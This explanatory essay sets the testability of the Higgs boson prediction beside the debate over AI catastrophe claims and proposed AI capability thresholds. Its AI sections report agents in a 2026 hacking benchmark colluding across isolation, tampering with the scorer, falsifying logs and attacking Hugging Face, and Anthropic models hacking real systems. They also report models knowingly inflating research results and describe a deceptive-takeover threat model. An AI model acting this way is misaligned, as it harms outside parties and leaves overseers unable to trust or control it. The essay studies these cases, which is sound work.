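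The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem argued that no experiment tests a hypothesis alone. To predict a result, scientists combine the hypothesis with many auxiliary assumptions, for instance about how their instruments work. If the prediction fails, they can conclude only that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, so they can keep the hypothesis and blame an assumption. Refuting one hypothesis also does not prove its rival, since there may be others that nobody has thought of.

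Both problems apply to the Higgs search. If ATLAS and CMS had found nothing, a defender of the boson could have blamed the calculated production rate or the detector simulation, or suggested that the boson decays invisibly. Mättig and Stöltzner quote the philosopher Imre Lakatos: "No experiment is crucial at the time it is performed". In his view, scientists can recognise a crucial experiment only later, when they know how the whole research programme turned out.

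Mättig and Stöltzner nevertheless consider the Higgs discovery a crucial experiment. They point out that physicists compared two hypotheses, the Standard Model with a Higgs boson and the same theory without one, using the same detectors, background estimates and rules of analysis for both. To explain the data without the boson, a critic would have to change one of these shared assumptions. The critic could not do so freely, because physicists had tested each assumption separately, many before the LHC existed and others with the LHC's own data.

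Mättig and Stöltzner admit that this does not give certainty. Every auxiliary assumption has an error, so experimenters can show only that a hypothesis makes the data very improbable, and they need a convention, such as five standard deviations, for when to reject it. Duhem is still right logically, but Mättig and Stöltzner claim that his objection rarely matters in practice when scientists have tested the auxiliary assumptions and know how large the errors are.

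They also propose a broader definition. An experiment with a significant result is crucial if it is decisive for the development of its field and either adds a new concept or rejects an established concept or a proposed solution to an important problem. The Higgs discovery met this definition. It revealed the first apparently elementary particle without spin and made models without a Higgs boson very hard to defend. Models with several Higgs bosons, or with one made of smaller parts, were not ruled out.

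*Crucial Experiments* (2026) similarly argues that an experiment can be crucial without being decisive. A crucial experiment must confirm one of the hypotheses it tests and refute the others, but it need not eliminate every possible rival. These definitions avoid Duhem's conclusion because they require less of a crucial experiment than he did. Mättig and Stöltzner's definition is also hard to apply in advance, because nobody yet knows which result will be decisive for a field's development.

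A no-lose theorem addresses one of Duhem's two problems because it doesn't require a complete list of rival theories. The alternative to a Higgs boson was anything that stops the growth of WW scattering, including mechanisms nobody had imagined. Duhem's other problem, the reliance on auxiliary assumptions, remained. If the LHC had met Chanowitz's condition and found neither a light particle nor strong scattering, physicists would have suspected an undetected light particle or an error in the analysis long before they doubted unitarity.

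### Upper limits, likely scales and no scale

How much we learn from a null result depends on whether the theory sets an upper limit on the scale at which an effect must appear, only makes some scale likely, or predicts an effect without giving any scale.

| What the theory gives | Example | What a null result shows |
|---|---|---|
| An upper limit | Fermi's theory must give way to something new by about 3 TeV | At the limit, one of the premises is false |
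| A likely scale | Superpartners have masses not far above those of the W and Z | The theory is less probable than before |
| No scale | Dark matter consists of some unknown particle | The particle is not in the range searched |

The same theory can give an upper limit for one effect and only a likely scale for another. According to Mättig and Stöltzner, the simplest version of supersymmetry requires a Higgs boson lighter than about 130 GeV if the superpartners have masses of around 1 TeV. The limit rises only slowly for heavier superpartners, and more complicated versions raise it to about 150 GeV. If the LHC had excluded Higgs bosons up to that mass, the result would have counted strongly against these versions of supersymmetry. The boson it found has a mass of 125 GeV, which is within the limit.

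Supersymmetry sets no such limit on the masses of the superpartners. Before the LHC, physicists widely expected masses of around 100 GeV, according to *Prospects for supersymmetry at high luminosity LHC* (2025). In 1988 Riccardo Barbieri and Gian Giudice derived upper limits by allowing numbers in the theory to cancel to one part in 10, but they gave no strong reason for choosing 10. Their limits rise as the square root of the number chosen. Wells (2025), in *The Intrinsic and Extrinsic Hierarchy Problems*, calls a cancellation extreme only at one part in a million. Using that threshold in Barbieri and Giudice's measure would raise their limits by a factor of about 300 and put most of the allowed range far beyond the LHC's reach.

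Dardashti, Fischer and Harlander (2025), in *The life cycle of scientific principles*, report that physicists have repeatedly raised the amount of cancellation they permit, and that some now use it only to compare theories. An upper limit that moves in this way was only ever an estimate of the likely scale.

A prediction of a likely energy scale can still be tested if its supporters say in advance how likely it is. Suppose someone gives a theory a 50% chance of being true, and the theory implies a 90% chance of an effect below 1 TeV. If a reliable search up to 1 TeV finds nothing, the probability of the theory falls to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.5), or about 9%. If the theory had implied only a 50% chance of an effect in that range, its probability would fall to 33%. A supporter who chooses the figure after seeing the result can make the drop in the theory's probability as small as they like.

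Karl Popper's work explains the difficulty with a theory that gives no scale. Popper held that a scientific theory must rule something out, so that an observation could refute it. A single discovery could prove a bare claim that something exists somewhere, but no failed search can refute it, because the thing may be somewhere no one has looked. The claim becomes refutable only when someone adds where, or by what energy, the thing must appear.

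### Risky predictions and severe tests

Popper also valued risky predictions, which would probably fail if the theory were false. An upper limit does not make a prediction risky in this sense. Many different discoveries would satisfy "something new below 3 TeV", and finding one of them would give little evidence about which theory is right. The prediction of a W boson at about 80 GeV was much riskier.

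The philosopher Deborah Mayo has developed a related idea, the severe test. A claim passes a severe test if the test would very probably have shown the claim to be false if it were false. In the blog post *10 years after the July 4 statistical discovery of the Higgs*, Mayo (2022) says that the claim that the Higgs boson is real has passed such a test, because experimenters had made it very hard for a chance fluctuation of the background to look like a particle.

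The same strictness protects physicists from false discoveries. In December 2015, ATLAS and CMS both reported a small excess of events at 750 GeV, and theorists wrote about 500 papers to explain it, by Mayo's count. The excess disappeared when physicists collected more data. Mayo argues that negative results like this one are valuable because they stop physicists from building new theories on an effect that does not exist.

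A null result is a severe test of a claim if the experiment would probably have detected the predicted effect, had it existed. The LHC has severely tested many specific claims about superpartners with particular masses and decays, but it has tested the general idea of supersymmetry much less severely. *The LHC has ruled out Supersymmetry – really?* (2025) points out that in realistic models the new particles can mix and decay in complicated ways, which weakens the published mass limits even for the simplest version of the theory.

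### A theory without a guarantee may still be true

A no-lose theorem is a reason to expect that an experiment will settle something. The lack of one doesn't show that a theory is false, or even unlikely. In 1970, before anyone had calculated an upper limit on the mass of the Higgs boson, a critic could have said that the particle might always be just out of reach. No argument at the time ruled that out, but the particle was eventually found. The later calculations made the theory easier to test but didn't affect whether it was true.

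Demanding a guarantee before research begins would also stop people from finding one. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend, whom Fischer quotes in *Scientific Promise*, called this "putting the cart before the horse", since only the research can show how well an idea performs. Some important discoveries were outcomes that nobody had listed in advance. In 1965 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson were calibrating a radio antenna and could not get rid of a background noise, which turned out to be radiation left over from the early universe.

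Fischer therefore rejects the view that every experiment needs a no-lose theorem. Such a rule would favour fields with strong theories over those that still have to explore. For an exploratory experiment, *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments* (Fischer 2025) instead requires some initial reason to expect relevant results in the range it covers, equipment flexible enough to follow up what it finds, and a reasonable cost.

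The philosopher Michela Massimi defends the Future Circular Collider on similar grounds, arguing that physics often advances by excluding possibilities. Fischer agrees that an experiment need not test a definite hypothesis, but replies that excluding a possibility is valuable only if that possibility was plausible to begin with. Without a guarantee of discovery, supporters of an experiment have to show separately that the possibilities they hope to exclude are plausible.

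## Dangerous AI: the dispute over whether the claims can be tested in advance

Physicists who disagreed about whether the Higgs boson existed could still agree on how to test for it. Some people who warn about advanced AI believe the decisive evidence may come too late to act on, and their critics reply that such a warning cannot be tested at all.

The warning is that if developers used present methods to build an AI far more capable than people, it would pursue its own goals and kill or disempower humanity. Its best-known proponents are Eliezer Yudkowsky, who lost the 2009 bet about the Higgs boson, and his colleague Nate Soares.

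Developers train such a system rather than programming its behaviour line by line. They start with a neural network, which contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, and use gradient descent to change the numbers little by little until the output scores well. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that many different goals could lead to the same good scores, so nobody can tell from the scores which goals a system has acquired. Its goals would matter once it was powerful enough to act on them. Researchers use the term "alignment" for the problem of giving an AI the intended goals.

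### When proponents expect the evidence

In 2017 many AI researchers thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI as broadly capable as a person, was decades away and that safety work could wait. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) replied that anyone waiting for a clear sign that AGI was near would not get one.

The title refers to a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley. They asked groups of three students to complete a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke, and five of the eight groups did nothing. Of the students who were alone, 75% reacted. Yudkowsky concludes that a fire alarm works mainly by making it socially acceptable to leave, since smoke is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is. He expected smoke but no alarm with AI, writing that the smoke "is always going to be arguable" and that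 no sign short of "actual AGI" would settle the matter.

One reason is that a milestone looks different once someone has reached it. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, researchers mostly learned that a machine can play excellent chess without general intelligence.

The essay is about when AGI will arrive, so a reader could accept all of it and still expect AGI to be harmless. It gives no level of ability at which danger begins. But Yudkowsky did ask his opponents for a testable statement. At a conference where a panel of prominent researchers had agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked them to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident nobody would achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively suggested a robot that puts away dishes without breaking them, and a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences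 where a reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. His question was fair, and it is just as fair to ask it of someone who predicts disaster.

Yudkowsky came closer to describing a dangerous level in 2022, in *AGI Ruin*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he and Soares work. He writes that developers must succeed at alignment on the "first critical try", meaning the first time anyone runs a system at a "'dangerous' level of intelligence". In his view, they can learn from mistakes with weaker systems, but nobody would survive a mistake at this level.

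Yudkowsky gives no number for this level. He lists examples of what a system could do there, such as designing molecular machinery and paying someone to mix the ingredients. It could also get onto the internet without permission and build a smarter system on the computers it can hack, or manipulate people as if they were machinery. Researchers could in principle look for such abilities, but the list is open-ended and he doesn't say which should appear first.

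Yudkowsky also explains why weaker systems might not reveal the problem. Some faults may appear only in more capable systems, or return after a first repair. One such fault is behaving well in order to deceive developers. He guesses that about half of the alignment problems of a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, would first appear later than this one. An AI would seriously consider a takeover only when it expected to win, so a long record of good behaviour before then is compatible with his view.

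In December 2023 Thane Ruthenis argued in a forum post, *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, that the warnings concern a kind of general reasoning that the language models of the time lacked, so findings about those models, reassuring or not, did not carry over to systems that would have it. This went further than Yudkowsky, who accepted in 2022 that developers can gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems. Ruthenis, too, described the dangerous systems by how they would think and gave no measurable threshold.

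In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares call the gap between "before" and "after" the central difficulty of alignment. Before, the AI is "not powerful enough to kill us all" and cannot resist attempts to change its goals. After, it "must never try to kill us, because it would succeed". Engineers can test their ideas only before the gap, but the ideas must work the first time after it.

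Again there is no number, and this time the book defines the level by the outcome, whereas a win condition in particle physics is defined independently of the result. An AI has crossed the gap if it could kill everyone, so no experiment could show that an AI past the gap would fail if it tried. The argument could be wrong only in its further claim that alignment methods which work before the gap will fail after it.

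### The charge of unfalsifiability

Matthew Barnett called the case for AI doom unfalsifiable in 2024. The next year he, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu made the charge at greater length in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to the book by Yudkowsky and Soares. The three co-founded Mechanize, a company that wants AI to automate work, and its critics say it is helping to destroy the world.

Yudkowsky and Soares have a theory about what developers' current training methods produce. Barnett and colleagues write that if the theory makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems, it is "functionally unfalsifiable". They agree that it would be unreasonable to ask for an actual hostile superintelligence as proof.

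Barnett and colleagues also object to how the theory's proponents have treated new evidence. They say that Yudkowsky, who was writing about alignment long before language models existed, did not foresee that systems with today's abilities would be easy to make friendly. When friendly systems appeared, he and Soares said their theory had always allowed for them. Barnett and colleagues call this a theory that "only ever explains data after the fact".

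Yudkowsky and Soares discount a chatbot's friendliness because developers train it over and over until it says friendly things, so its saying them is weak evidence about what else is going on inside. Barnett and colleagues respond by comparing the chatbot to a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. They argue that the cookies could be part of a plot to poison everyone, but that nobody should believe this without specific evidence. The comparison leaves out the training, though, since no one has made the coworker bring cookies by adjusting their brain every time they failed to.

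Two of the complaints are also in some tension. Barnett and colleagues say that people rarely, if ever, catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, and that the theory "would most naturally predict" such plots. If it does, it is falsifiable and the evidence counts against it, but if it makes no prediction about present systems, their good behaviour cannot count against it. The claim that the theory predicts such plots doesn't fit what Yudkowsky wrote in 2022, when he expected an AI to consider a takeover only once it could succeed. S.K., a user of the internet forum LessWrong who answered the essay almost paragraph by paragraph, similarly argues that no known model could survive without people or take over, so a model would gain nothing by trying. The stronger complaint is that the theory predicts too little about present systems.

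Yudkowsky and Soares do offer some evidence from present systems. An online appendix to their book lists six cases, including models that cheated regularly on programming tasks, models that resorted to blackmail or chose to let someone die in invented scenarios, and chatbots that drove users to delusion. They say one would expect these cases if AIs have "alien drives", but not if it is easy to make AIs nice. Barnett and colleagues reply that people also cheat and blackmail, so the cases suggest human drives. S.K. counters with a version of ChatGPT that became preoccupied with spirals and got users to post about them, behavior for which it is harder to find a human parallel.

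This argument is unlikely to settle much, because neither side said beforehand which behaviour would count as alien. The label also matters less than it seems to because, as S.K. points out, AIs with ordinary human drives could be dangerous too, given what groups of people have done.

### What the proponents can answer

The end of a process is sometimes easier to predict than the path to it. Yudkowsky has long used chess as an example. Someone who plays a much stronger opponent can be confident of losing without knowing any of the moves in advance. In the same way, he can expect people to lose a conflict with a superintelligence, though he doesn't know how they would lose or what the years before it will look like.

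This is a good answer to anyone who demands a detailed forecast. Physicists in 1977 could not say what they would find near 1 TeV either, only that the growth of the amplitude had to stop. But they derived that limit from laws that experimenters could test at lower energies, and the chess player knows from many earlier games that the stronger side usually wins. The AI claim has much weaker support. It is fairly easy to believe that a superintelligence would win a conflict, but the claim that it would want one depends heavily on a comparison with evolution, which Yudkowsky himself calls "our one data point". Evolution selected people for reproducing, but it produced people who use contraception.

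Barnett and colleagues think evolution is the wrong data point. Evolution can change only the genome, which contains little of what a brain learns in a lifetime, whereas gradient descent directly adjusts every number in the network. They think human learning is a better comparison. A child who grows up where everyone considers lending at interest immoral will very likely think so too. S.K. replies that societies have taught people just as firmly to avoid sex outside marriage, but with less success.

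A second answer is that evidence tests a theory only against a rival. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast "alien drives" with a rival theory, that niceness is easy. Companies train chatbots to be friendly, so friendly chatbots are about equally likely under both theories and give little reason to prefer either. Serious misbehaviour is more likely if alignment is hard, so it can be stronger evidence than good behaviour.

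Anyone who counts incidents as evidence that alignment is hard must also count the years without one, though each quiet year counts for less. If, for illustration, the chance of a serious incident in a given year were 30% if alignment is hard and 10% if it is easy, an incident would triple the odds that it is hard. A quiet year would multiply those odds by 70/90, or 0.78, and five would multiply them by 0.28, slightly more than cancelling one incident. Someone who agrees with Ruthenis that current systems provide nearly no data should learn nearly nothing from either incidents or quiet years. The proponents have not published figures of this kind, so nobody can say how many quiet years would have changed their minds.

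A claim can be hard to check and still be true, as the history of the Higgs boson shows. Barnett and colleagues go too far when they treat the lack of a test as a reason to find the danger implausible. The lack of a test is a good reason to distrust great confidence, such as Yudkowsky's in 2022, when he thought survival was unlikely with the techniques then available. S.K. makes a weaker case that doesn't need this confidence, arguing that building a superintelligence would be a bad idea if it had a 20% chance of killing everyone, even with an 80% chance of bringing about a utopia.

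### The same question for the critics

Barnett and colleagues believe developers can make AI safe the way engineers made cars and aeroplanes safe, by releasing successive versions and fixing the faults they find. What result would show that they are wrong?

Their main argument is that the gap between "before" and "after" is not sharp. They point out that Microsoft is hard to control and impossible to simply switch off, but could not easily take over the world. They expect a similar stage in which AIs can resist control in some circumstances, and they expect people to use that time to notice and correct problems. As evidence, they cite OpenAI's language models, which became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5 although nobody discovered a general solution to alignment.

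This view is easier to check against present evidence than its rival, because anyone can test whether newer models behave better than older ones. But Barnett and colleagues don't say how much worse a model would have to behave, or at what level of ability, before they gave up the view. A new fault doesn't refute it, since the view is that faults will appear and developers will fix them. Only a fault that developers couldn't fix in time would refute it, and that fault might cause the catastrophe.

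They do name one condition under which their argument would fail, which is an instantaneous change from an AI too weak to resist control to one that can destroy humanity. That condition is stricter than necessary, because a change over several months would also defeat the argument if developers needed longer than that to find and repair a serious fault. Yudkowsky had this kind of worry in 2022, when he expected a rapid gain in ability to bring out many faults at about the same time. S.K. adds a fictional scenario in which a company improves its models step by step and still doesn't notice the fault until a late version.

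### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July 2026

Eight months after Barnett and colleagues published their essay, OpenAI tested tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. An agent is a model that works through a task on its own, for instance by running commands on a computer. In each exercise, the agent had to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag, to prove it had succeeded.

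OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another. But according to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a system OpenAI had provided for installing software. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

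The trouble usually began with agents whose exercises were impossible, though ExploitGym's designers had not intended any to be. Within hours, agents worked out how to generate the correct flag for any exercise. But their written reasoning shows that they expected the automated scorer to read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained improperly. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had not included that check. Hundreds of agents then looked for ways to deceive or tamper with the scorer, and the attack on Hugging Face seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the scorer worked.

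Some agents also tried to falsify the record. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, an agent made it look as though it had run one command when it had run another, though always on a small scale. Some agents risked failing their own exercise to get information for the others, which is hard to explain if each agent was only maximising its own score.

Wijk and colleagues describe the limits of their investigation. They spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from the report. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Readers on LessWrong objected that an investigation on these terms was not independent. The report is therefore more likely to omit something serious than to exaggerate, since OpenAI had ample opportunity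 to correct any exaggeration.

### Anthropic's incidents

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported three cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during hacking exercises. It later found a fourth. In each case the model was told it had no internet access, but a setup error had given it access.

In the case Anthropic considers most worrying, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model attacked other real systems but stopped when it recognised they were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but attacked anyway because it assumed the company was part of the exercise.

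Anthropic first described these as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, after its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but had little effect on what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The company found no sign that any model had pursued a goal beyond its exercise, worked with other agents or tried to escape oversight.

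A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) added cases that the company rated as much less severe, with minimal effects. For example, Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website and had worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies.

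### Whether anyone had named such events as a test

Neither Yudkowsky and Soares nor Barnett and colleagues had said in these writings that an event like the one in July would count for or against their claims. In the discussion under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a LessWrong editor recommended the METR report and commented that such things had been "already predicted long ago". The editor added that people had expected ruthless and deceptive pursuit of arbitrary goals in general, but that the editor, at least, had not predicted the details or that it would happen in 2026.

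Both sides can fit the incidents into what they had written. Barnett and colleagues had named reward hacking, or cheating to get a good score, as one of the more plausible future risks, and the July incident was reward hacking on a very large scale. The agents were trying to pass an exercise and showed no interest in killing anyone. Yudkowsky had long warned that AIs would deceive the people who judge them. But *AGI Ruin* describes a hostile AI that gives no sign of its aims until it is almost certain to win. The agents in July attacked another company when they had no prospect of winning anything larger, and they left tens of thousands of messages behind. If that description applied to present models, the incident would count against it.

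The incidents are harder to reconcile with the critics' account of the trend. Barnett and colleagues had cited the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-5 as evidence that correction works, but one of the models involved in July was GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model in that series. Anthropic's pre-release tests of its own models also "did not anticipate" what happened. Anthropic has since made some progress. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about these results because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation.

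A fall from 80% to 30% is what one would expect if step-by-step correction works, but 30% is still far too high for a system that people rely on. Barnett and colleagues had not said how fast such rates should fall, so they can count the result as progress, while a proponent of the warning can point to the remaining 30%.

One of the incidents bears directly on the disagreement about time. Correction can work only if developers find a serious fault before they build a system that is too powerful to correct. Anthropic's fourth case, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, happened in January 2026. The company found it about seven months later, in August, after its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. By then newer Claude models had broken into real systems too.

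## Dangerous AI: proposed thresholds and what each would settle

Legislators, AI companies and evaluators have published many figures for how advanced an AI must be before it needs special attention. Most are precautionary thresholds, points where extra care begins without a prediction that anyone will find a problem. If a doctor recommends heart checks from the age of 50, a healthy patient of 51 doesn't prove the doctor wrong. By contrast, an upper limit for a test, such as the 3 TeV for Fermi's theory, is a prediction that can fail.

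### Training compute

Compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the easiest scale to define. A developer can estimate it in advance from the number of chips and how long they will run.

| Operations | Source | What applies above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | MIRI's draft international agreement, 2025 | Training under supervision |
| 10²⁴ | The same draft | A ban on training |
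| 10²⁵ | The European Union's AI Act | The developer must assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents |
| 10²⁶ | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | The largest developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents |

Developers passed all four figures some time ago. *Checking in on AI-2027* quotes a figure of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Outside estimates for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, are around 5 × 10²⁶, or 500 times the level at which MIRI would ban training.

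None of these figures came with a prediction of what would happen above it. European lawmakers only presume that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is risky, and a developer may argue that its own model is not. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest an even lower limit, based on owning more than eight of the best chips of 2024, because nobody knows how to calculate how many chips would be fatal. That is a coherent reason for a low limit, but it also means that passing the limit safely would not be evidence against their view.

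On the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander considered the complaint that people had worried about models of 10²³ operations, then 10²⁴, then 10²⁵, and had been wrong each time. He replied that someone who expects danger at some level has not predicted it at every level along the way. A doctor who gradually raises the dose of a new drug may worry at each increase, and the drug will still become poisonous at a high enough dose. A reader asked what to do when there is no clear point at which "they/we should've been dead by now". Another reader answered that the arithmetic is the same as for any delayed event, once someone has chosen a variable and assigned probabilities to its values.

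Suppose someone is 80% sure that a dangerous level exists between 10²⁵ and 10³⁵ operations, with an equal chance for each factor of ten. If AI reaches 10²⁷ operations without proving dangerous, the 80% should fall to 76%. If the same person had put the level between 10²⁵ and 10²⁸, it should fall to 57%. The evidence is the same in both cases, so we can't tell how much it should lower the estimate until someone states the range.

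There may be no fixed amount of compute at which AI becomes dangerous. Another reader of the blog thought that many defenders with models trained with 10²⁶ operations could stop a hostile model trained with 10²⁷, in which case the danger would depend on how far one model is ahead of the others. Algorithms also improve every year, so a model trained with 10²⁵ operations now is more capable than one trained with the same number in 2023.

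### Levels of ability in the companies' safety policies

Companies that train the largest models have policies based on what a model can do. Each policy covers help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and each has levels for AI research, because an AI that improves AI could make every other ability arrive sooner. The versions published in 2025 included these:

| Company | What a model must do to reach the level |
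|---|---|
| Anthropic, lower level | All the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely |
| Anthropic, higher level | Cause two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 average, within one year |
| OpenAI, "High" | Help each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | Work as a superhuman research scientist, or cut the time between model generations to a fifth of what it was in 2024, for several months |
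| Google DeepMind | All the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost |

When a model reaches a level, the company applies stronger safeguards. OpenAI said it would halt development of a model that reached "Critical" until it had specified adequate safeguards. The companies did not say that the worry would be mistaken if a model passed a level without causing harm, and they do not need proof of danger before they act. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a weapon. This is reasonable as a safety policy, but it does not settle whether the worry is correct.

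Anthropic at least states its higher threshold as a number, and may be close to it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up the company's research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the finding as a possible doubling of the pace. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of that evidence could also plausibly be read in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

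### How long a task an AI can finish

METR's best-known measure expresses ability in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the 50% time horizon, the length of task, timed on human experts, that a model completes half the time. If t is the time a person needs and h is the horizon, the fitted chance of success is

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h, the chance is one half. It is an average over very uneven results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks of about that length the model always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

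The first paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth since then has been faster. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) withdrew the forecast as too low within two months, when Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. The uncertainty range for that figure was 5.3 to 66 hours, because few tasks remained that the models couldn't do. Only 31 of the 228 tasks that METR (2026) was using took a person eight hours or more.

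*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November with much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the best models can now finish work that takes a person about a week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles every 3.6 months. The models did worse on tasks that need judgment. For example, Newsroom America reports that the models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

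*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changes by less than 10% under different assumptions, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could move the time horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way. At the present pace, a factor of 2.3 is about four months of progress. If someone had named a dangerous task length, these estimates would be precise enough to predict roughly when models would reach it.

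The choice of tasks matters far more, and can change the same model's horizon from minutes to weeks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check than on METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds that horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google are 33 and 41 times shorter than those extrapolated from METR's chart for the same models at 80% reliability. Redwood Research puts the gap for typical work inside AI companies at only a factor of 2 or 3.

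METR doesn't predict disaster at any particular task length either. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) notes that people who fear an AI catastrophe have used the chart as evidence that one is near, although it doesn't measure the likelihood of a takeover. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach a year of human work around the middle of 2028. If it does and nothing terrible happens, no one will have been refuted, because no one said that a year was the dangerous length.

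### Full automation of AI research

A better candidate is the point at which AI can do all the research needed to improve AI. It is a definite event, and many of the most serious forecasts depend on it. The Decoder describes Anthropic's version as a system that designs its own successor without human help. In June 2026 the company said this had not happened but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

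In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested one part of it for the research group Epoch AI. They asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to each invent a better technique for the later stages of training, and gave them 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. Human researchers had recently published such a technique, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, but neither model had seen the paper.

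Sol reached 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after Owen and Bye adjusted for its slower training and excluded gains from repeated runs. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, and their written reasoning shows they knew this would inflate the results. Two newer models had probably seen the paper in training but still did not match it, so coming up with the right idea was only part of the difficulty.

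This is a single, hard task, and AI already helps a lot with a different one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people spent eight hours making a training program run faster, with help from either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. But AI can make people much faster without replacing them. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* makes the related point that most tests of AI research use narrow tasks with checkable answers. Epoch AI has tried to cover the work these tests miss by listing more than sixty tasks in an AI company's research and rating how far AI automates each, from 0 to 5.

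METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* cites economic models in which many years of progress take only months once AI does all of this work. In the simplest model, the number of chips stays fixed and only the software improves. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research per month. But ideas get harder to find, so each doubling needs more research than the last.

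The balance between the two depends on the rate of return r, which is how many times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles once. Each doubling of efficiency then needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, and the AI does that research twice as fast. The time per doubling therefore changes by a factor of 2^(1/r)/2. If the first doubling takes six months, the model gives:

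| r | Time for each doubling, relative to the last | Fifth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 12 months |
| 1 | 1 | 6 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3.8 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.5 months |

Above r = 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. At r = 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into about four and a half years. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, in a 2025 model for the research group Forethought, considered values from about 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 as the central value, so the critical value of 1 is well inside their range. Ho and Whitfill, also writing for Epoch AI, argue that the debate rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve them.

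### Two attempts to find an agreed test

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, looked for questions that could settle the dispute. In 2023 it brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks, and it published the results in 2024. The worried group were experts in the field, and most of the sceptics were forecasters with excellent records on other subjects. The discussions hardly changed either group's estimates. By the end, the typical worried participant gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a comparable collapse) by 2100, and the typical sceptic gave 0.12%.

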